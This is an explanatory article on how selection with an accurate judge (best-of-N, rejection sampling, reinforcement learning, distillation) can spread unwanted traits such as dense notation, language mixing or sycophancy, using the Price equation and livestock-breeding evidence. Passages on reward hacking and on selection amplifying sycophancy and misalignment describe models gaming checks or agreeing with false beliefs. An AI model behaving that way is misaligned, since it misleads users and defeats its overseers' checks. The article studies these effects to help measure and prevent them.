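# How an accurate judge can still select for unwanted traits during sampling and search

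## What an accurate judge guarantees and what it leaves open

Many AI systems write several outputs for one request and keep only those that score highest. For example, a coding assistant may draft twenty programs and return one that passes the tests, or a laboratory may gather thousands of correct solutions from one model to train the next. The *generator* is the model that writes the candidates, together with its prompt and sampling settings. The *judge* scores the candidates, and it can be an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or a reward model (a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output). *Quality* is the property that the judge's designers want it to score, such as correctness. A *trait* is any property of the outputs, or of the model behind them, that quality does not include, such as a language, a style, or a motive.

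A judge that scores quality without error can still change how common a trait is. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions to a mathematics problem and 400 are correct. Suppose also that 60% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones have an unwanted trait, a dense notation that users cannot follow. Then 360 of the 1,000 solutions, or 36%, have the trait. An answer key that accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one keeps 400 solutions, of which 240, or 60%, have it. This rise of 24 percentage points, from all candidates to the selected ones, is the *enrichment* of the trait.

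The enrichment arises because the generator's correct solutions differ in style from its wrong ones, even though the answer key doesn't mention notation. The *slope* of trait on quality, b = Cov(trait, quality) / Var(quality), measures that difference over the generator's outputs. When quality is simply right or wrong, the slope equals the share of correct solutions with the trait minus the share of wrong solutions with it, here 0.4. The next section uses the slope to predict the enrichment.

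The more accurate a judge is, the more strongly it selects for any trait that correlates with correctness. If the key were wrong about a random fifth of the solutions, it would accept 320 correct and 120 wrong ones, and 49% of those 440 would have the dense notation, a smaller share than with the accurate key.

Large searches already use exact judges. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics in 88 hours in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended problem,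 as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judge errors.

Ordinary judges are less accurate. Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a solution, according to Gupta and Joshi, but they recognize only 86% to 93% of correct solutions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these were usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Such errors make a checker select for style. An auditor who finds a style spreading should rule out these errors before considering whether an accurate judge could have selected for it.

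### Four procedures that select

In *best-of-N* sampling, the generator draws N outputs for one prompt and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. *Tree search* applies the judge before an output is complete. The generator proposes several ways to continue the output, the judge scores them, and the search extends the ones that score well.

*Rejection sampling* draws outputs and keeps all that pass a test, often as training data. It selects both within and between prompts, because an easy prompt contributes more accepted outputs than a hard one. *Distillation* trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which may or may not have been selected first. The *transmission* is what the student learns from those outputs, and it can differ from what they visibly contain.

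*Selection strength* is how much a procedure raises average quality. The operator sets it through N, the acceptance threshold, or the number of rounds.

### What the optimality result covers

An accurate judge is one that ranks every pair of candidates correctly by quality. The definition follows the usual measure for reward models, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state formally. Take a prompt x and two outputs y and y′, and write r for the judge's score and r* for the true quality. The judge ranks the pair correctly if

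sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)),

and its accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. The sign of zero is zero, so a perfectly accurate judge must give equal scores to equally good outputs. It cannot prefer one correct solution to another because of its notation. Any enrichment must then come from a link between trait and quality in the generator's outputs, or from a tie-breaking rule outside the judge, such as code that returns the shortest program among those that pass.

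Accuracy also depends on the test pairs. One reward model in the experiments of Razin and colleagues correctly ranked 76% of pairs from a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs that the generator itself had written. For a pipeline, the relevant figure is accuracy on the generator's own outputs.

For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that no judge does better than a perfectly accurate one. An accurate judge ranks any N candidates in order of true quality, so its top choice is the best of them. Another judge choosing from the same candidates can at most match it. Since this holds for every draw, it also holds on average over draws.

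"Optimal" here means the highest expected quality for a given prompt, generator and N. The theorem covers no other property of the outputs. Suppose a second generator also solves 40% of problems, but uses the dense notation in 20% of its correct solutions and 60% of its wrong ones. The guarantee is the same for both generators, but selection makes the notation more common in the first generator's outputs and rarer in the second's.

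The guarantee does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the spread of the scores matters as well as their order. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely differed. True quality rose more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models, even though the best of those correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs.

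### How this differs from reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Most work on selection gone wrong concerns scores that depart from quality. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it:

- regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal;
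- extremal: strong optimization leaves the range in which the correlation held;
- causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, so that pushing on one does not move the other;
- adversarial: an agent manipulates the proxy.

All four need a gap between proxy and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes this gap as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. If ξ is normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and stronger selection makes the results worse. With an accurate judge, no discrepancy can change the order of two candidates, so none of this happens at any selection strength, but the dense notation still spreads.

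Reward hacking is the same failure described in terms of the model being trained. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the checker accepts, and studies when training raises the share of hacks. An accurate pass-or-fail judge accepts no hacks, so every accepted response that shows the unwanted trait is also correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run cannot reveal hacks on its own, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. They propose checking some accepted responses against the truth. But if the judge is accurate, this check will find no errors, however common an unwanted trait has become. To detect the change, an auditor has to measure the trait itself before and after selection.

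The causal form of Goodhart's law is closest to this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Selection with an accurate judge also yields longer answers, because informative answers tend to be longer, but these answers are better. An operator who dislikes long answers therefore has no scoring error to correct.

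### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The same thing happens in biology, where a trait can spread without helping the organisms that have it. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait, which occurs when individuals with the trait are on average fitter than those without it, from selection *for* a trait, which occurs when having the trait causes them to survive and reproduce better. Sober illustrates this with a toy, described in *From Toys to Games* as a stack of platforms with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, filled with balls of different sizes and colors. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the base, so there is selection of green balls, but the selection is for smallness.

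Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outbreed those without, both traits spread, and an observer cannot tell which one mattered by counting the survivors. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favors. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) replies that selection for a trait is a matter of causation, and that experiments can separate causes that always occur together in nature. An experimenter could muffle the heart and see whether the animal does worse, then stop the heart from pumping but keep the thumping noise.

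In a pipeline, being kept plays the role that survival plays in natural selection. An answer key does not respond to notation, since it still accepts an accepted solution after someone rewrites it in plain prose with the same steps and answer. But a trait can also help to produce quality, which matters for the choice of defense. Suppose a generator gets more answers right when it checks each step by substituting numbers, and this habit makes its solutions long. Selecting for correctness then also selects for the habit, even though the key does not check for it.

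Selection can enrich a trait equally whether the trait helps produce correct answers or merely accompanies them, but removing the trait has different effects. Replacing dense notation with plain prose loses no correct answers if the notation merely accompanied them, whereas forbidding the checks that helped produce them loses some. Editing finished text cannot distinguish the two cases, since the answer is already there. Telling them apart requires changing how the generator works and counting how many solutions are correct.

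### The objection that such a judge is not accurate

A skeptic can argue that this is an ordinary scoring error and nothing new. Calling a trait unwanted means saying that it makes an output worse. An accurate judge ranks outputs by how good they are, so it ranks an output with the trait below an otherwise equal one without it. If outputs with the trait keep winning, then on this view the judge has failed to count something that matters.

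The objection is right about a judge of total value that chooses a single output for a single use. Such a judge weighs the notation against everything else, so the optimality result applies to total value. The trait may still become slightly more common. Suppose the judge scores solutions from the first generator, preferring a plain correct solution to a dense correct one, and any correct solution to any wrong one. With three draws, the share of dense notation rises from 36% to 38%, because a dense correct solution is often the best of the three. With ten draws, it falls to 17%, whereas a judge of correctness alone, breaking ties at random, would raise it to almost 60%. The judge of total value returns a dense solution only when none of the other draws is better.

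Most judges in use do not score total value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) observes that rewards from automatic checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Whether a judge has made an error therefore depends on what its designer chose to score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes a judge that checks only the final decision in a model's explanation. It may judge decisions flawlessly, but it prefers the less faithful of two explanations 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, because faithful and unfaithful explanations both contain the right decision. Even if we call this judge inaccurate, checking the decision more reliably would leave the share of unfaithful explanations unchanged or raise it. Reducing that share requires scoring faithfulness as well or changing the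 generator.

Harm can also lie outside the output being judged, contrary to what the objection assumes. It sometimes lies in the whole collection of outputs. For example, a thousand programs may all rely on the same software library, which is a sensible choice for each one, but a single flaw in that library then breaks them all. A judge that looks at one program at a time finds nothing to mark down, even if it assesses each program correctly. In other cases the harm falls on prompts that the judge never sees. A team might try twenty system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request, and keep the one that gives the most correct answers in mathematics. If that prompt tells the model to commit to an answer without caveats, it helps mathematics users but harms people with medical questions, even though every mathematics score was correct.

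Finally, some harm appears only once a model has learned from the selected outputs. A terse proof serves an expert who wants to know whether a theorem holds, and a judge of its total value to that expert can rightly give it full marks. But a student model trained on a hundred thousand such proofs may answer beginners tersely too. Students can even take on traits that no reader would notice in the training text, as the section on distillation discusses. Reinforcement learning adds to this without a separate student, since GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, amplifies whatever the judge accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. To rank these outputs as the objection requires, a judge would have to predict how each proof, combined with all the others, will affect a future model. Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers don't measure this effect, and a person reading one proof at a time could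 hardly predict it.

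## Predicting the shift in a trait from the generator's own samples

Before selecting anything, an operator can predict how far selection will shift a trait. This requires a sample of the generator's outputs, a quality score and a trait measurement for each output, and a formula that biologists have used since the 1970s to study evolution.

### The Price equation

George Price derived the formula for natural selection but meant it to cover any kind of selection, as Frank explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012). T stands for the trait. It can be a quantity, such as an output's length, or it can be 1 for outputs that have the trait and 0 for the rest, in which case its average is the share of outputs with the trait. Each output has a weight w, its frequency after selection divided by its frequency before. The weights average 1 because the frequencies sum to 1 both before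 and after selection. In the earlier example, where the answer key keeps 400 of the 1,000 solutions, each correct solution has a weight of 2.5 and each wrong one has a weight of 0.

Write E[·] for an average over the generator's outputs. The average trait is E[T] before selection and E[wT] after it. Since E[w] = 1,

change in T = E[wT] − E[T] = E[wT] − E[w]E[T] = Cov(w, T).

In the example, 24% of all solutions are both correct and dense, so E[wT] = 2.5 × 0.24 = 0.60. Subtracting E[T] = 0.36 gives 0.24, the same enrichment we found by counting. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives this covariance form for both yes-or-no and measured traits.

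Cov(w, T) is the whole change when the selected outputs are themselves the product, as when a system returns its best answer to a user. If a developer trains a model on them, transmission matters too, and the full Price equation adds a term for it:

total change = Cov(w, T) + E[w ΔT].

Here ΔT is the trait of whatever the new model produces as a result of a selected output, minus the trait of that selected output. Frank describes this transmission term as covering everything beyond selection. It equals the new model's average trait minus the average among the selected outputs, so calculating it doesn't require tracing which training example led to which new output. If 60% of the accepted solutions use dense notation and the trained model uses it 50% of the time, selection contributed +24 points and transmission contributed −10.

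Critics, including the biologist Martin Nowak, have called the equation a tautology that explains nothing. Frank agrees that it is an identity and defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. The criticism does matter to an operator, who can't use the equation to predict anything without assuming how the weights relate to the trait. The equation alone also can't be used to predict the result of several rounds of selection and training, because each new generator has its own covariance, which the operator has to measure again.

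### The shift equals the slope times the gain in quality

Write Q for quality and E[T | Q] for the average trait among outputs of quality Q. Assume that an output's weight depends only on its quality, which is true of an accurate judge that breaks ties at random. (In best-of-N an output's fate also depends on its rivals, so w is its average weight over the rivals it might meet.) Assume also that E[T | Q] is a straight line, a + bQ. Then

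change in T = b × change in Q.

To prove this, note that all outputs of the same quality have the same weight. Replacing each output's trait by the average for its quality level therefore leaves E[wT] unchanged:

E[wT] = E[w(a + bQ)] = a + b E[wQ].

Without selection, the average trait is E[T] = a + b E[Q]. Subtracting this from the average trait under selection gives a shift of b(E[wQ] − E[Q]), which is b times the gain in average quality. Here b = Cov(T, Q)/Var(Q), the slope of trait on quality defined earlier.

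The proof does not depend on the form of the weights, so best-of-3, best-of-100 and an acceptance threshold all shift the trait by the same amount per unit of quality gained. They differ only in how much they raise quality.

When quality is simply right or wrong, the straight-line assumption always holds, because a line passes through any two points. In the example, the slope b is 0.4. Best-of-3 raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 78%, so the share with dense notation rises by 0.4 × 38 = 15 points, to 51%. Best-of-10 raises correctness to 99% and dense notation to almost 60%. Dense notation can't exceed 60%, its share among correct solutions, because selection can at best return a correct solution every time. Pass-or-fail selection shifts traits most on hard prompts, where correctness has more room to rise. If a generator already gets 95% of answers right, correctness can rise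 by only five points, so with the same slope dense notation can rise by only two.

### A more accurate judge shifts the trait further

The result also covers judges that make mistakes, if their mistakes are unrelated to the trait among outputs of equal quality. Outputs with and without the trait then have the same average weight at each quality level, and the proof still holds with that average in place of w. One example is the answer key that was wrong about a random fifth of solutions. Of the solutions it accepted, 73% were correct, a gain of 33 points. Multiplying that gain by 0.4 predicts that dense notation rises 13 points, from 36% to 49%, which matches the result from counting.

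Animal breeders have a formula that makes the role of accuracy explicit. When they select on one trait, X, another trait, Y, changes by the *correlated response*

CR = i × h × r × σ.

| Symbol | In breeding | In a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| i | how far the chosen parents' average for X lies above the herd's, in standard deviations | the same for the judge's scores |
| h | correlation between an animal's measured X and the genetic value it passes on (the square root of heritability) | correlation between the judge's score and true quality |
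| r | genetic correlation between X and Y | correlation between quality and the trait |
| σ | standard deviation of the genetic values for Y | standard deviation of the trait among the outputs |

The formula assumes that score, quality and trait are linearly related. For best-of-10 with normally distributed scores, i, the average number of standard deviations by which the chosen output's score exceeds the mean, is about 1.54. If the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the trait rises by 1.54 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.23 standard deviations. A perfect judge choosing from the same ten outputs would double the rise to 0.46.

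The perfect judge also doubles the gain in quality, from 0.77 to 1.54 standard deviations, so the trait shifts by the same amount per unit of quality as before. An operator who is content with the old gain can have the perfect judge choose among three outputs instead of ten. Quality then rises by 0.85 standard deviations and the trait by 0.25, close to the results with the less accurate judge.

Some judges do favor a trait among equally good outputs, as when a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers. The Price equation then has an extra piece:

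change in T = b × change in Q + E[Cov(w, T | Q)].

The last term is the covariance of weight and trait among outputs of equal quality, averaged over quality levels. It is zero for a perfectly accurate judge. Correcting a judge that favors the trait therefore removes this term but increases the gain in quality, so the trait may end up either more common or less common. For example, suppose the slope is 0.4, the biased judge raises correctness by 20 points, and its bias adds 10 points to the trait's frequency. Selection on quality adds another 8, for a total of 18. An accurate judge that raises correctness by 50 points would add 20.

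### When the relation bends among the best outputs

A straight line can fit most outputs well and still fail for the few that strong selection keeps. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how selection and training increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. They show that best-of-N changes the average of any trait by

N × Cov(T, U^(N−1)),

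where U is the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than the given one. This is the Price equation with w = N·U^(N−1), and it holds when no two outputs tie. (With a pass-or-fail judge, ties are the rule. If a share p of outputs passes, each passing output has a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p and each failing one a weight of (1 − p)^(N−1).) As N grows, the weight concentrates on the very best outputs.

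Suppose a trait appears in 50% of the top tenth of outputs by quality and in 10% of the rest, so 14% of all outputs have it. A straight line fitted to the trait against quality rank, which runs from 0 for the worst output to 1 for the best, has a slope of 0.216. The table compares the straight-line prediction with the true result.

| N | Share predicted from the slope | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
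| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 24% |
| 16 | 24% | 43% |
| 64 | 24% | 50% |

The prediction is exact for N = 2 because the weight 2U increases linearly with rank. By N = 16, the trait rises three times as much as predicted.

A bend can even reverse the direction of the shift. For example, a trait might appear in 40% of outputs in the lower half of the quality range, 90% of those in the top hundredth, and 10% of those in between. Its overall share is 26%. Best-of-4 lowers the share to 15%, but best-of-100 raises it to 61%. Shapira and colleagues describe the same possibility for training, where a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. A pilot run with a small N can therefore show an unwanted trait becoming rarer even though a large N would make it more common.

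The remedy is to use the whole curve, E[T | Q], instead of its slope. If the weights depend only on quality, the change in T is Cov(w, E[T | Q]), whatever the curve's shape.

### The direction of the shift when the curve only rises or only falls

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a result about selection that holds without a linear relationship or an accurate judge. In their setup, a sampler draws k independent outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. η(s) is the share of misaligned outputs among those with score s, where "misaligned" can stand for any yes-or-no trait. Their Proposition 3.2 states that selection amplifies misalignment if η never falls as the score rises, and suppresses it if η never rises. Both effects strengthen as k grows.

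The proof has three steps.

1. Let F(t) be the probability that a single output scores at most t. All k outputs score at most t with probability F(t)^k, which is no larger than F(t) and shrinks or stays the same as k grows. The top score therefore exceeds any given level at least as often as a single score does.
2. The selection rule uses only the scores. If the top score is s, the output with that score is misaligned with probability η(s). The misalignment rate after selection is thus the average of η over top scores, and the rate before selection is its average over single scores.
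3. A curve that never falls consists of a starting level plus upward steps. Each step adds its height times the probability that the score gets past it. By the first step of the proof, that probability is at least as high for the top score and never falls as k grows, so neither does the average of η. For a curve that never rises, the steps go down and the inequality reverses.

The paper's main text states that misalignment strictly increases, but its appendix proves only that misalignment cannot fall. If η is flat, misalignment does not change, and a strict increase requires η to rise somewhere in the range of scores the generator produces. The proposition's heading uses "iff", but the proof establishes only one direction, and in the example above, best-of-100 amplifies a trait whose curve falls before it rises.

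With an accurate judge, η is the curve E[T | Q], so the proposition gives the direction of the enrichment and the fixed-slope result gives its size. An operator should check this curve before attributing a change in the trait to selection. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the curve was nearly flat in most cases, and selection explained little of what they saw (see the section on testing).

### Reinforcement learning

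Reinforcement learning shifts a model's outputs towards those with a high reward r. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model, equal to a number β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A smaller β allows more optimization, so 1/β plays the part of selection strength. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for what is 1/β here.)

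The best possible model under this objective produces each output with its original probability times the weight

w = e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the original model's outputs. Dividing by Z makes the weights average 1. The change in T is therefore Cov(w, T) once more, as Shapira and colleagues prove. To see how T moves as optimization increases, write θ = 1/β. The average trait is then E[T e^(θr)] / E[e^(θr)], with both averages taken over the original model's outputs. The quotient rule gives its derivative:

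dE[T] / d(1/β) = Cov(T, r),

where the covariance and the average trait are those of the model at the current β. When optimization begins, that model is still the original generator, so ordinary samples reveal the initial direction. If the trait is yes-or-no and a share p of outputs has it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between outputs with the trait and outputs without it. A trait that is very rare or nearly universal therefore moves slowly at first.

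If the reward scores quality accurately, these weights depend only on quality, and the fixed-slope result applies again. Suppose the answer key gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. The share of correct solutions rises from 40% to 83%, and the share with dense notation rises from 36% to 53%. Dense notation again increases by about 0.4 percentage points for each point of correctness. Actual training only approximates this reweighting, because a change that raises the reward on one prompt also affects the model's answers to others.

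Shapira and colleagues tested whether the covariance predicts the direction of the shift. They took questions in which the user asserts something false and instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then ran best-of-N with another model, agreement increased with N on those questions and decreased on the others. This supports the formula, but the reward models sometimes scored false answers above true ones, so they were not accurate judges. The scored answers were also written under instructions to agree or correct, and may differ from those a generator writes without such instructions.

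### How to measure the slope

1. **Sample.** Draw many outputs for each prompt, for example 64 for each of 200 prompts, using the same system prompt and sampling settings as in production. Keep all of them, including the failures.
2. **Score.** Record the quality and the trait of every output. Whoever or whatever measures the trait should not see the quality score.
3. **Compute the slope within prompts.** Subtract each prompt's own averages from Q and T. Then multiply the two differences for each output, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared differences in Q.
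4. **Plot the curve.** Rank the outputs to each prompt by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot the trait's share in each group, pooled over prompts.
5. **Add an error bar.** Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recompute the slope. Do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The third step matters because prompts differ in difficulty as well as in style. Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with equal numbers of outputs for each:

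| | Correct | Dense among correct | Dense among wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard prompts | 10% | 90% | 70% |

On both kinds of prompt, correct solutions use dense notation more often than wrong ones, with a slope of +0.2. Across all the outputs pooled together, 36% of correct solutions and 64% of wrong ones are dense, a slope of −0.28. Best-of-N returns one answer per prompt, so it selects only within prompts, and with a large N it raises the share of dense solutions from 50% to 60%. Predicting from the pooled slope would wrongly give a decrease.

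Rejection sampling behaves differently. If the operator keeps every correct solution, only 36% of the resulting dataset is dense, because 90% of it comes from easy prompts. The Price equation separates the two effects, since biologists also apply it to individuals within groups, as Frank describes. With prompts as the groups,

Cov(w, T) = average over prompts of Cov(w, T) within each prompt + covariance across prompts of average w and average T.

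Here selection within prompts adds 3.6 points and selection between prompts removes 17.6, for a net change of −14 points. An auditor who looked only at the net change would miss that selection favors dense notation on every prompt.

If the slope varies from prompt to prompt, the operator should multiply each prompt's slope by that prompt's expected gain in quality and average the products, because prompts with more room for improvement contribute more to the shift.

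The operator can predict the trait's share under best-of-N directly from the decile plot. If the groups are numbered from 1 for the lowest scores to 10 for the highest, the best of N outputs falls in group d with probability (d/10)^N − ((d − 1)/10)^N. Multiplying each group's probability by the trait's share in that group and adding the results gives the predicted share. With N = 16, the top group alone has a probability of 81%, so the operator should divide it further and draw well over 16 outputs per prompt. The plot should also state which end has the highest scores, to prevent a misreading. Africa and Mani number their groups from the highest scores down, and they describe one curve that rises from left to right as consistent with amplification. That curve shows less misalignment among high-scoring outputs, so under their own proposition it predicts suppression.

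The fifth step resamples whole prompts because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. For a single prompt, the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions is enough. With 400 correct and 600 wrong solutions, the slope of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the predicted enrichment of 24 points is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Rare traits need larger samples. If 2% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones have a trait, distinguishing the slope from zero takes about 1,200 of each.

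Errors in measuring the trait also affect the slope. A classifier that detects 90% of dense solutions and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones measures a true slope of 0.4 as 0.34. If it makes mistakes more often on wrong solutions than on correct ones, it can show a slope where none exists, so people should check a sample of its decisions at each quality level.

Finally, the operator has to choose which quality scores to use. To predict how the current judge will shift the trait, the operator can regress the trait on that judge's own scores. With the key that errs on a fifth of solutions, 49% of accepted and 26% of rejected solutions are dense, so the slope is 0.23. Keeping only accepted solutions raises the share with a passing score from 44% to 100%, and 0.23 × 56 gives the 13-point rise in dense solutions found earlier. But this slope understates how much a better judge would shift the trait.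 Predicting that shift requires true quality scores, at least for a subsample that experts have checked.

### Evidence from livestock breeding

Over the past century, livestock breeders have chosen animals largely by measured production, and a scale or milk meter is an accurate judge of what it measures. According to van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, selecting for production also selected for poor fertility, because production and fertility have an unfavorable genetic correlation. Fertility declined most in dairy cattle, which breeders selected mainly for the yield of milk, fat and protein. In pigs, selection for fast, lean growth made a metabolic disorder called porcine stress syndrome more common. Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, reports that behavioral,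 physiological and immunological problems often accompany higher production in broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle.

Artificial insemination let breeders use a few outstanding sires very widely, and the resulting inbreeding also reduced fertility and spread genetic defects. Records of falling fertility in commercial herds therefore reflect both inbreeding and correlated response. Experiments that breed separate lines for high and low values of one trait provide better evidence of correlated response.

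*A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* (Rauw, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) reviews many such experiments. The largest figure comes from silver foxes selected for tameness. By the 45th generation, their blood levels of the stress hormone cortisol had fallen threefold at rest and fivefold under stress, although nobody had selected for cortisol. A weak stress response may be part of what makes a fox tame, so low cortisol could be a trait that helps produce the desired quality.

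According to the review, differences in physical activity also account for about 10% of the variation in how much growing cattle eat beyond what their size and growth require. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, as in the worked example above. Selecting animals that need less feed should therefore make them less active, and researchers have found this in selected lines of hens and pigs.

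Findings on aggression conflict. Poultry selected for body weight fought less, and hens from feed-efficient lines were also less aggressive, which fits the idea that efficient animals save energy by fighting less. But hens selected for egg production became more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens. Rauw and colleagues suggest that the setting explains part of the difference. When breeders choose the most productive individuals from birds living in groups, they may choose those that win food from the others. When breeders instead selected on the performance of whole groups, pecking and cannibalism declined.

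The same quality can also come from different genes with different side effects. In beef cattle, variants that disable the myostatin gene increase muscle but reduce fertility and make calving harder. A gene called callipyge gives sheep similar muscles without these problems, according to one study that van Marle-Köster and Visser cite, although the meat is less tender. Breeders selecting for muscle would thus get different side effects in the two species, even if they measured muscle equally accurately in both. Likewise, a slope measured on one generator may not hold for another, or for the same generator with a different prompt, so the operator should measure it again whenever the generator or prompt changes.

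## Why unwanted traits come with good outputs

A positive slope means that good outputs have a trait more often than bad ones. This can happen for three reasons. The trait may help produce quality, as when checking each step makes a solution longer and more often right. A common cause may also produce both the trait and the quality. For example, a generator that plans before it writes may get more answers right and also define more symbols, which makes the text dense. Or the training data may have paired the two by accident. If one careful author who liked dense notation wrote most of the correct solutions in the training data, the generator can learn the notation along with the author's methods.

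When an unwanted trait and good outputs share a cause, an operator should remove the trait and leave the cause alone, because removing a trait lowers quality only if the trait helps produce that quality. Suppose planning leads to both correct solutions and dense notation. Forbidding the notation would not make the solutions less correct, but forbidding planning to get rid of the notation would also eliminate many correct answers.

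### Telling the explanations apart

The basic test is to force or suppress the trait while the generator writes, then measure quality. In the running example, 240 of the 360 dense solutions are correct (67%), compared with 160 of the 640 plain ones (25%). If the dense notation causes the whole difference, forbidding it should lower the share of correct solutions from 40% to 25%, and requiring it should raise the share to 67%. If the notation accompanies correct solutions without causing them, the share should stay at 40% either way. About 150 solutions per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25%.

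An operator can force or suppress a trait by instructing the generator, training it further, or blocking certain words as it writes. Any of these methods may also disrupt the generator, so a fall in quality after suppressing a trait can overstate how much the trait helps. A rise in quality is stronger evidence of the trait's effect, because disruption would have lowered quality.

If neither change affects quality, the operator can look for a common cause by holding the suspected cause fixed. If planning is the common cause, for example, dense and plain solutions that all began with a plan should be correct equally often. The operator can also check a generator trained on other data, where an accidental pairing should disappear but a link that comes from the task itself should recur.

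### Mixing languages

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the model's reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a set format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance.

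That loss suggests that mixing languages helps. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that mixed languages in 77% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy on these problems by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on 118 problems from China's college entrance examination.

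Li and colleagues also tested individual switches by completing each solution with and without the switch. Of 2,670 switches on the examination problems, some of which the researchers had forced, 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% hurt.

They also tracked a smaller model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. At the start, 25% of its responses mixed languages, and these scored 0.44 on average, against 0.28 for single-language responses. After 1,800 steps, every response mixed languages. The reported shares are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests about 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, the initial gap of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.14 and could be due to chance, although mixed responses also scored higher at the next three checkpoints.

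Selection among the original model's responses can't account for all of this rise. If the score is the share of correct answers, 34% of the correct responses mixed languages at the start. If that share was the same on every prompt, always picking a correct response would have raised mixing only from 25% to 34%. The rest of the rise came from changes in the generator during training. At step 1,200, responses in a single language scored slightly higher than mixed ones, yet mixing went on to reach 100%.

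The benefit seems to come mainly from using the language a model reasons best in. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) restricted three models to particular scripts as they solved logic puzzles. For puzzles in Hindi, forcing the models to reason in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%. Disruption from the restriction can't explain this result, because accuracy rose. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, reasoning in the puzzle's own script worked about as well as unrestricted reasoning. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one of them.

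Training a model to give correct answers can make it switch its reasoning from a language it handles poorly to one it handles well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes such training on translated grade-school math problems. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on the Ukrainian version, its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3% as it switched to English. The same model trained on the Chinese version gained 7 percentage points in accuracy and kept reasoning in Chinese.

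In another run, the researchers sampled training answers less randomly. The model kept 81% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 66% accuracy, so about two-thirds of the original gain didn't require English. The remaining 5 points are a rough estimate of what English added, since less random sampling may also have slowed learning.

English helps the trained model produce correct answers, so suppressing it lowers accuracy. This is true even though English arguably has this advantage only by accident, because most of the training text was in English. Knowing how a trait arose is therefore not enough to tell how much removing it will reduce accuracy.

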